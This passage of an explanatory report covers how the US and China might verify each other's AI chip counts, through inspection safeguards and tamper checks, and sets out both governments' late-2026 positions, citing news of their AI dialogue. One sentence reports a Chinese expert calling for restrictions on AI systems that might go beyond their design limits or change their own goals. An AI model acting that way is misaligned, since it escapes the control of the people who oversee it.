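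As a precaution, the host country could reject individual inspectors, search their equipment and keep any device that had been near a server. Both sides could also buy two identical instruments and let the host choose one at random to take apart. An inspector who had tampered with one would have a 50% chance of being caught, and one who had tampered with both would certainly be caught if the host knew what to look for.

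These precautions protect designs and software better than locations, because once inspectors have visited a secret site, their government knows where it is. The addresses of many large commercial datacenters are already public, so a visit there reveals less than a visit to a military bunker. The two countries could begin with commercial sites and see whether the inspectors kept to the rules, while counting chips at sites still closed to inspectors as unverified.

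### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the presidents agreed to continue it in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

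Bessent described the agenda for the next talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command. Neither topic requires a government to reveal how many chips it has. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that their understanding about military decisions did not appear in any written statement.

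The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or either side raised chip counts. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *Introducing Plan A* is more hopeful about China, arguing that Beijing shares many American worries about AI and would benefit from an enforced tie because it is behind in the race.

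China has no known official position on mutual chip counts. On 4 December 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned the "abuse of export controls" and warned against a technological iron curtain, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). China's questions to Nvidia about location features suggest that it would distrust any system controlled by an American company. But these statements concern rules that the United States imposes on its own, and China might respond differently to a system that let it inspect American datacenters in return.

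DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December opposed calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might go beyond their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Neither proposal would require counting chips. The experts favoured working with the United States on safety, though they were not speaking for the Chinese government.

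China would also have to disclose more as it relies less on imported chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Anews. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, Udinmwen reports. As this shift continues, foreign sellers' records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and China would have to open more of its own factories and company records for the United States to be as confident in the count.
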